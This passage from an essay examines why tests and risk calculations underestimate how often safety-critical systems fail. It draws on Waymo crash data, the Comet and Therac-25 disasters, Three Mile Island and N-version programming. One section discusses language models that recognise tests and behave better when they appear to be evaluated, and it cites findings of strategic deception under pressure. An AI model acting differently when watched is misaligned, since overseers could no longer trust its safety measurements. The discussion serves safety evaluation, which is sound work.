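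A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, though Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that regulators require and lets others download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

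The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so their agreement on injuries is reassuring. They are not fully independent, since both rely on mileage figures from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

Much less is known about deaths. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. The company says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have killed about three people over the same distance. Waymo's cars had only about three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, so at most about three can have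 been fatal. This rules out a death rate many times the human one. A lower death rate is still the best guess, because cars that prevent 19 out of 20 serious crashes probably prevent some of the fatal ones too. But this is an inference from other crashes, and there are too few deaths to confirm it.

The total also combines miles from every version of the software and hardware that Waymo has used without a driver. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total. Both points are fair, but passengers ride in the current version, and an update last week could have introduced a fault that was absent during the 271 million earlier miles.

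Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning that it had none in either city. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same 67 million miles, and the chance of their having none is less than one in ten thousand. In Atlanta, they would have had about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and the chance of their having none is about 15 percent. The same percentage is therefore strong evidence in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta.

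The results from the cities support one another, with injury crashes 65 to 90 percent below the human rate in all five areas. Waymo (2026) adds that its results stayed steady while it merged its service areas around San Francisco and began serving airports. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the same announcement that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. The service would probably also do well in a sixth city with similar roads and weather. But none of the five gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways.

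### Starting with more than the mileage

Kalra and Paddock assumed that nobody knows anything about the car except how far it has driven. Developers know more than that, and they can fairly object that the calculation leaves out what they know.

Zhao and colleagues use a "conservative Bayesian" method to account for this knowledge. Bayesian statistics starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. With so few failures to learn from, the starting belief can determine the result. To guard against this, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic starting belief consistent with them.

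Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10 percent is all on the possibility that the car is just slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Her odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. The road test has to roughly double her odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If she is only 10 percent sure, her odds start at 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

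The saving depends on that initial 90 percent confidence, which a developer cannot assume just for convenience. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop, which engineers can check by established methods. That is a good reason for confidence, but the seven embankment engineers were experienced too, and none of their ranges contained the true value. The method cannot correct an overconfident starting belief, though it is strict in other ways. However far the car drives without a death, this assessor can never claim that it is more than 100 times safer than a human driver, because she started with no grounds for believing that. If 43 people died during testing, she would need 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20 percent below the human one, compared with 5 billion under the classical method.

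The same method can be used to count old miles after a software update or a move to a new city. Suppose the first assessor has her 69 million clean miles, and the company then changes the software. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no more miles. If she is 99 percent sure, she needs another 19 million, and if she is 80 percent sure, she needs about 170 million, which is more than the original test.

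Oddly, knowing something about the old version leaves her worse off than she was at the start. She no longer has direct grounds for trusting the new version, only an 80 percent belief that it is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the other 20 percent is the chance that the old version was superb and the new one is unacceptable. Driving the old version cannot reduce that doubt, because a superb old version would also have had a clean record. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their basic results to the period between one significant software update and the next, unless the assessor models the change explicitly. Frequent updates may well make a car safer, but its developers then have to keep explaining why the old record still counts.

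### Simulation, faster tests and proof

Developers can also test self-driving cars in simulation. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones. Developers can't simply add the two totals, because the value of simulated miles depends on how closely the simulator resembles real traffic.

Simulation helps most when testers use it to concentrate on rare dangers. If another car cuts in sharply once every 10,000 miles, testers can make it happen every 10 miles and count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the driving needed, but it works only if testers know how often cars really cut in and have thought of cutting in as a danger.

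Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software affects deaths, which road miles have not settled. But the simulations cover only crashes that people got into, and the software may get into others that people would avoid.

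Testers can save a lot of time by skipping the idle periods between inputs if a system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a safety system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days. At one input an hour, they would need 32 years. A flight-control system takes about 10 inputs a second, which leaves no idle periods to skip. Testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

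Software does not wear out, and a given program either meets its specification on every input or does not. If engineers can prove mathematically that it does, they do not need a million years of testing. But the specification may be wrong, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander. Zhao and colleagues also point out that engineers lack ways to prove the correctness of the machine-learning software at the core of a driverless car. Proof is more practical for the simple backup systems around it, and its best use may be to justify the assessor's initial confidence.

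### Learning from near-failures

A clean record leaves out near misses. A car that passes a cyclist with two metres to spare and one that passes with two centimetres have both avoided a crash, so the rule of three counts them the same. Researchers can learn more from each mile if they record how close the car came to a crash. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists measures based on near-collisions among the proposed ways to reduce road testing.

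Near-failures are useful evidence about safety only if they are related to the failures that cause harm. Companies testing driverless cars have often counted "disengagements", in which control passes from the software to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues think that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. The trend could mislead because the count depends on how readily the test driver takes over, and because software could learn to avoid many harmless hesitations without getting any better at handling a situation that kills people.

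Researchers can measure unusually well how close a language model is to failure, because the model's replies vary and the probability of each one can be estimated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used this to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would respond harmfully, such as by helping to synthesize a dangerous chemical. A request with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful response will almost certainly look safe if tried once, but it is closer to failure than a request with a one-in-a-trillion probability.

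They then looked at the highest probabilities in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, suggests that the maximum should grow regularly as the sample gets larger. After a suitable logarithmic transformation, the highest values fall close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. Their forecasts were useful for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and most were within a factor of ten of the worst request's measured risk.

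This forecast improves on the rule of three, which can give only an upper limit on the risk when nothing has gone wrong. A tenfold error is tolerable if the forecast risk is far below the acceptable level, but the forecast is not much help if the two are close. It also assumes that future requests will come from the same pool as the test requests, so it does not cover people who study the model and search for ways to break it.

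Some failures give no warning. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software with a hidden maintenance mode. One particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then routinely fails to do its job. If that combination never occurs in testing, the record will contain no failures or near-failures, however carefully testers look for them.

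## How real use differs from the test

Critics who say developers underestimate real use think many dangers are like the hidden maintenance mode that testers never happen to switch on. Their argument has four steps.

1. Developers test a system under the conditions that they have thought of and can reproduce.
2. Real use adds other conditions.
3. Some of those conditions cause harm.
4. A developer who expects the failure rate in tests to hold in real use will therefore underestimate the harm.

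The last step does not quite follow from the others, because a test can also be harsher than real use, and a developer who relied on it would then expect too much harm. The argument needs a reason to think that tests usually understate the harm. A fairly good one is that developers fix the faults their tests reveal. After several rounds of testing and repair, the remaining faults are mostly ones that the tests cannot trigger. The system will then do better in those tests than in use, much as a student who has practised on old exam papers does better on those papers than on a new one.

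### Birds and jet engines

A test result is a good guide to real use only if the test resembles real use in every respect that matters. It is hard to know whether it does, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of relevance. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that the number of respects that might matter is in principle unlimited, and engineers have no rigorous way to check that they have thought of them all.

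Downer's favourite example is the test of whether a jet engine can swallow a bird. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes the version that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required at the time. Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at full climbing power and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a compressed-air cannon. The engine may be ruined, but it must not catch fire, throw broken blades through its casing or become impossible to shut down. It must also keep running for five minutes with at least three-quarters of its output after a volley of eight birds weighing a pound and a half each and another of sixteen three-ounce birds.

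The FAA tries to make its bird-strike tests realistic. It prefers freshly killed birds because frozen ones may contain ice or dry out as they thaw. But it specifies the birds' weight and not their species, so chickens stand in for ducks and gulls, even though birds of equal weight can differ enough in density to change the damage they do. The tests use sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas. The tests included large birds only one at a time, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009 an airliner hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and came down in the Hudson River. Everyone aboard survived, but 62 people died in 1960 when starlings brought down an airliner at Boston.

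Critics also object that the cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, while aircraft may fly at 250 knots at the heights where they meet birds. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier, because the impact at 200 knots puts more stress on the critical part of the blade. The pilots' union calls that an unproven assumption. Experts cannot correct for the difference by adding a margin if they disagree on whether a faster bird makes the test harder or easier.

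Downer argues that a rough resemblance between test and use is good enough for ordinary claims but not for a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If an overlooked condition brought down an aircraft once in ten million hours, that claim would be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and nobody would notice the condition in a test. He is answering several historians of engineering who think worries about the gap between test and use are overdone. He accepts the point of one of them, Edward Constant, that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Engines routinely swallow birds without trouble, and an engine that could survive a flock of geese would be too inefficient to be worth building.

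Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the FAA's assessments predict. Downer credits this to long service experience with designs that change slowly, rather than to the tests. If he is right, the problem of relevance should be worst for a design with no close predecessors.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner and cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as its competitors. To keep passengers comfortable in such thin air, the cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and let it relax again. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after bearing it thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue.

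British rules required De Havilland to test the Comet's cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company built two cabin sections and tested them at twice the working pressure. It pressurised the front section about 30 times to between the working pressure and double that, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure. The company and the British regulator believed that a cabin that survived double pressure would never fail from fatigue in service.

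By the middle of 1952 engineers had begun to doubt this. In the summer of 1953 de Havilland tested the same front section again, applying the working pressure about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample because the company wanted its aircraft to last for 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline withdrew the fleet, and a committee reviewing the possible causes thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin because their fatigue test seemed to have ruled it out. The airline made dozens of changes and resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21.

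The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a tank of water. Engineers filled the cabin with water and pumped more in and out to imitate the change of pressure on each flight, while jacks bent the wings as gusts would. They used water because it hardly compresses, whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. After the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, or 3,060 in all, the cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch, and the metal there showed fatigue.

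The aircraft in the tank lasted 3,060 flights, and the test section lasted 18,000 pressurisations. The test section's earlier overload to twice the working pressure probably explains most of the difference. Gauges near a window corner on the tank aircraft implied that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The alloy breaks at about 65,000. Doubling the pressure should have doubled the stress at the edge to 86,000 and torn the metal, yet the test section had survived.

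The section survived because the metal at the corner yielded, stretching permanently by an amount too small to see, while the skin around it took up the rest of the load. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched spot, which was now slightly too large for the space. The spot therefore began each later cycle already compressed, and the working pressure pulled it less hard than the same spot on a new aircraft. The strength test had in effect made the section more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in passenger service had gained this resistance, because none had gone above about one and a third times the working pressure.

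The court called this at least a partial explanation but said it could not be proved directly. Chance may explain some of the difference, since nominally identical structures under high stress can vary ninefold in how long they last. The test section also ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the critical windows, and the court could not tell whether the bulkhead had made the section stronger or weaker. In 1956 the British authorities changed the rules to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

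De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Harper, told the inquiry he had known an overload might lengthen the test section's life, but had thought 18,000 pressurisations were enough to allow for this. The court found his judgement reasonable for its time, and a margin of more than twenty times the busiest Comet's total seems generous. But nobody had measured how much the overload lengthened the section's life, so it was impossible to tell how much of that margin applied to aircraft in service.

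The decision to resume flights after Elba is harder to defend. The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that no cause had been found but saw no justification for special restrictions. The regulator's chairman wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". This was true, but the possibilities considered did not include fatigue of the cabin.

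Even the tank test made the aircraft seem longer-lived than it was, because it left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing. One of the laboratory's experts estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank corresponded to about 2,500 in the air. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later, simpler test of another Comet, in which engineers changed the pressure but did not bend the wings. A crack first came close to bursting this cabin after about 6,000 cycles, roughly twice the life of the aircraft in the earlier test, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Two aircraft are a small sample for something as variable as fatigue, but the paper concludes that the usual simplifications are likely to give a longer life than an aircraft will have in service.

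The researchers also found that inspectors could not reliably make up for a misleading test. By the time a crack had grown to a quarter of an inch, the metal had used up about 90 percent of its life, and the researchers found cracks that short only because they had stripped the paint and knew where to look.

The Comet's windows were rectangles with rounded corners of three-inch radius. Many people have heard that it crashed because the windows were square, and the FAA's own account attributes the failures to "squarish" windows with abrupt corners. The court traced the first fracture in the Elba break-up to the roof, beside one of two small windows that covered radio aerials, rather than to a passenger window. It thought the fracture had probably begun at a bolt hole. The aircraft tested in the tank failed at an escape hatch. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution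 to Safety* notes that investigators never found where the Naples aircraft began to fail.

The court identified excessive stress around the corners of windows and other openings as the fundamental cause, so the popular story about square windows is right that corners mattered. But in the later test every crack started at a rivet hole near a corner rather than at the edge of the opening, where the stress was about twice as high. Atkinson and colleagues explain that a sharp-edged hole can triple the stress around it. De Havilland's engineers had looked for fatigue at the windows, and a test result had reassured them, although the popular story makes the disaster look like a drawing error that any competent engineer would have caught.

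### The Therac-25

Testing of the Comet left out some of the loads on a piece of metal, and testing of the Therac-25 radiation machine left out an operator who could type quickly. Most of what is known about the Therac-25 case comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on public documents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how the software was written is incomplete.

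Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer in two ways. For shallow tumours, it spread a weak beam of electrons over the patient's skin. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient would receive an enormous overdose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it carried over from the older machines.

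The operator typed each prescription at a terminal. When she reached the bottom of the screen, the program began to set up the machine, and the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds to adjust. If she had typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, she could move the cursor up, correct the letter and return to the bottom of the screen. If she did this within the eight seconds, the screen showed the correction and the turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the program left the beam at its X-ray strength. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the article, reports that different parts of the program shared memory with no reliable way to synchronize them. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the parts run.

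An operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions could work fast enough to cause the fault without trying, but a new operator rarely could. The hospital in Tyler, Texas, had used its machine for about two years and treated more than 500 patients before the fault injured one of them in March 1986. He should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but probably received more than 16,000. Practice normally makes an operator safer, but here it had gradually made the operator fast enough to reach a part of the program that the tests had missed.

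The Therac-20 had the same fault. Nobody knew until after the accidents at Tyler, because its interlocks stopped the beam and the only symptom was a blown fuse. Its years of safe use were therefore evidence about the software combined with the interlocks, which AECL had removed from the Therac-25.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have found the problem because the company assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. The analysis covered only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random electrical disturbance. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either number. A company representative later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he explained that he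 meant 2,700 hours of use.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people, some of whom died of their injuries. AECL had chances to learn from each case. After the first, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers took three days to reply that it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the failure, guessed that a switch on the turntable was to blame, and modified it. The company admitted it was unsure of the cause but claimed the change had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

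The next overdose happened in December at Yakima, Washington, on a machine that already had the modification, and left red stripes on the patient's hip. AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. When the first patient at Tyler was hurt, AECL's engineers again said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into use, and three weeks later it overdosed another patient. This time the hospital's physicist and the operator kept trying until they could reproduce the failure at will, and found that it depended on typing quickly.

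AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used for such corrections. The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different fault, which disabling the key did not fix. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the position of the turntable. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

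Leveson and Turner think the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents. They say most accidents involving computers come from requirements that omit or mishandle some condition, and relatively few from coding errors. The Mars Polar Lander was a later example of faulty requirements, and testing its software against the specification would not have saved it. The industry has not gone back to independent hardware backups either. Three decades after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

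### Normal accidents and Three Mile Island

Better tests, such as fatigue tests on an unused cabin or trials with fast typists, might have helped in all these cases, but Charles Perrow argued that testing is not enough for some technologies. According to his theory of normal accidents, certain kinds of system will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people test and run them.

Perrow thought that nuclear plants had two properties, complex interaction and tight coupling, and his main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar, unplanned and hard for operators to see. An assembly line has many parts but is not complex in this sense, because each station affects the next in an obvious order. In a tightly coupled system, effects spread quickly and automatically, with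 little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the physicists can carry on teaching if the sociology department collapses.

The accident began when moisture leaked from a blocked water filter and tripped valves that controlled the flow of water to the cooling system. Backup valves should have let in water from another source, but somebody had left them closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that showed this. As the reactor heated up, the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water poured out while an indicator on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut. (Downer, whose summary of Perrow's account supplies most of these details, says the valve failed to open, but the reactor drained because the valve failed to close.) The operators misread the state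 of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

These faults were all ordinary, since filters clog, valves stick and tags hang in front of lights at every large plant. The complex interaction came from how they combined. A stuck valve with a working indicator would have been a nuisance, and so would a misleading indicator on a working valve. The coupling came from the reactor's heat, which kept building up whether or not anyone understood what was happening.

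Perrow called such accidents inevitable partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a plant has a billion combinations of small faults that would lead to disaster, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63 percent. Testers cannot try a billion combinations, and fixing the one that occurred leaves all the others. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common or because most accidents are of this kind.

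### How much of this was unforeseeable?

Some of Perrow's critics argued that accidents are not inevitable, because careful organisation seemed to keep some complex systems safe. Researchers at Berkeley studied what these "high-reliability organisations" have in common, using aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast-moving but rarely have catastrophes. Air traffic control is the better example, since the carriers' record is less impressive when accidents are counted per landing, as Dulac and colleagues pointed out. But even a spotless record over fifty years would not refute Perrow, because his theory sets no limit on how long an accident may take to happen. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* observes that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and some event still has to set the accident off. How often such events happen depends on the plant and the people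 running it. So even if Perrow is right that the accident rate can never be zero, the Berkeley group may be right that careful organisation can keep it low, which matters more to someone deciding whether to build a plant.

Which systems have the two properties is also hard to determine. Perrow placed technologies on a chart by judgement, without a scale that other researchers could use to reproduce his results. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has complained that whether an accident counts as normal is open to interpretation. Downer replies that a category can be useful even when its borders are vague, but he disagrees with Perrow about some cases, such as accidents involving the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, which he attributes to a single faulty latch. Three Mile Island is also hard to classify. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours before anyone blocked the leak, which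 is a long time for a tightly coupled system. The operators had time to act and lacked only a correct understanding of what was wrong.

Kroll and colleagues say that closer examination shows the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were well known beforehand. They argue that people failed to act on these hazards for social, political and economic reasons, and they reject the idea that such disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They agree with Perrow on Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger*, none of which he counted as a normal accident.

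They disagree about Three Mile Island, and the history supports Kroll and colleagues. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the company did not pass the warning on to its customers before the Three Mile Island accident. Although the exact sequence of filter, tag and valve was unforeseeable, the dangerous part, a stuck valve followed by reduced cooling, had already happened at Davis-Besse.

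However, their thesis is too strong as a general rule. It is open to the hindsight objection, and one of their own examples is evidence against it. A company built a model to choose patients for extra medical care and used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about racial bias but did not see that their measure introduced it. Careful developers are usually in this position, aware of a hazard but unable to recognize the specific form it takes in their own work.

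The Comet supports Kroll and colleagues least. It fits Downer's idea of an epistemic accident better than Perrow's idea of a normal accident, because one known process, fatigue, broke one structure, and the engineers had respectable reasons for their false belief. Harper's suspicion about the overload and the return to service after Elba are still reasons not to excuse the accident entirely. The Therac-25 was a small normal accident by Perrow's description, because two parts of its program interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen or could see on the screen, and they delivered the dose in about a second. That excuses the first overdose at most. By the time of the later ones, AECL had reports of injured patients but did not believe them. The goose strike over New York is different again, since everyone knew that geese fly in flocks and the regulator had accepted the risk.

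If hazards are mostly known, the best remedy is to make them easier to report and harder for managers to ignore. If many are unknowable before use, a developer also has to limit the damage from the first failure. One way is to include an independent interlock like the one AECL removed, which works even against faults nobody has thought of.

### Tests that the system can recognise

Language models have a wider range of uses than any aircraft or medical machine, so their tests leave out more. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews evidence that a model can look safe when testers judge each reply separately and still fail over a long conversation. For example, a user can spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking steps. Some models also keep a memory between sessions, so misleading material from one day can affect what the model does weeks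 later. A test that starts from a blank memory cannot detect this, just as a test on new metal cannot detect corrosion. The paper recommends testing whole interactions instead of single replies.

Longer and more varied tests would help with these problems, but a language model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. Older technologies did not have this difficulty, since a fuselage in a water tank behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The clues that a request comes from a tester may include an implausibly neat scenario or an obvious temptation to misbehave. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The change in behaviour need not involve any plan to deceive. A model whose training rewarded good behaviour in scenarios that looked like tests might behave better whenever a scenario looks like one.

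A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a safety measurement. In the earlier example, a company's 1,000 harmless test replies put its model's failure rate below 0.3 percent. Suppose the model recognised 900 of the requests as tests and would have behaved well on those however it behaves otherwise. Only the other 100 trials then measure how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, and the bound rises to 3 percent. The company would not know that the number was 900. It could count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be under test, but the model could recognise a test without writing that down, so the count is only a minimum.

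Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to compare one model with the next. Suppose that a new model scores the same as its predecessor on a developer's safety tests but mentions more often that it may be under test. The new model's score would be weaker evidence of good behaviour, although this would not show that it behaves worse with real users. Kasneci and Kasneci discuss experiments which suggest that models may deceive strategically under controlled pressure. They conclude that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over when the monitoring, tools or incentives change, but they do not conclude that deployed models are inherently deceptive.

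One way to make tests more like real use is to build them from records of real conversations. This should work reasonably well for a model that only answers questions. It is harder for a model that acts on a computer, because each action changes what happens next. Once the model does something the recorded model did not, the recording no longer shows what would follow, and the testers have to invent the rest of the scenario.

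## Why calculated risks of new systems come out too low

Tests cannot run long enough, or reproduce enough of real use, to show that a system fails only once in a million uses. Such claims therefore usually come from probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because engineers can measure those in a reasonable time. A small example shows how the calculation can go wrong.

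### Two pumps

Suppose two pumps cool a tank, and either one is enough. An analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident, here an overheated tank, and branches down to the failures that could cause it. She multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur, and adds them where any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. If each pump fails once in 1,000 uses, she calculates that both will fail together once in a million uses, without anyone having to run the pair that many times.

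Multiplying the failure rates of two pumps gives the correct chance of a double failure only if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure makes the other's no more likely. If each pump fails once in 1,000 uses, multiplying gives one double failure in a million uses. But suppose a failing pump has a 1 percent chance of bringing down the other, perhaps by flooding its motor. One pump or the other fails in about 2,000 of every million uses, and 1 percent of those failures spread, adding about 20 double failures. The total is about 21 in a million, or 21 times the calculated risk.

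Even a 1-in-2,000 chance that a single failure spreads would double the calculated risk. To rule that out by the rule of three, engineers would have to watch 6,000 single failures without seeing one spread, which would take about 3 million uses. Testing the pair directly to the one-in-a-million level would take just as many, so the calculation saves testing only because the analyst assumes independence without testing it. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about redundant programs that vote on an output. Without assuming independence, they see little hope of avoiding direct measurement of joint failures, though they do not rule out that somebody will find another method.

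Backups in aviation have sometimes failed together, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes some cases. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four engines stopped, though they restarted at a lower altitude. The industry had thought all four engines stopping so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any indication of it as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the necessary seals. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket received a number too large for it to process and switched control to an identical computer, which shut down for the same reason.

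Backups can even add to the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one engine to fly. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the extra engines nearly eliminate the risk of losing all power but nearly double the risk of an explosion.

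### Programs that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs can also understate the risk that they fail together. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* did not fail independently, although students at two American universities had written them separately from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and it had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then compared its answers on a million test inputs with those of an older program that had already been tested on several million.

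Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment.

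About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these were subtler than the rest. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, missed one of the two possible arrangements. Shared faults turned up across both universities, so the students had not copied from one another. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes.

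The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs and that voting could still be worthwhile. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had misdescribed it.

A recent repetition supports both the result and the caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on models from several companies and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, against an expected 115. Many of the programs shared a mistake, which was to confuse the smallest circle that encloses three points with the circle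 that passes through all three.

Majority voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that an average group of three would have failed less than once. An engineer who multiplied the individual rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

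### The Reactor Safety Study

The first detailed, full-scale risk assessment of this kind was the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Sixty scientists under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated that an American power reactor would have a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the accompanying press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident.

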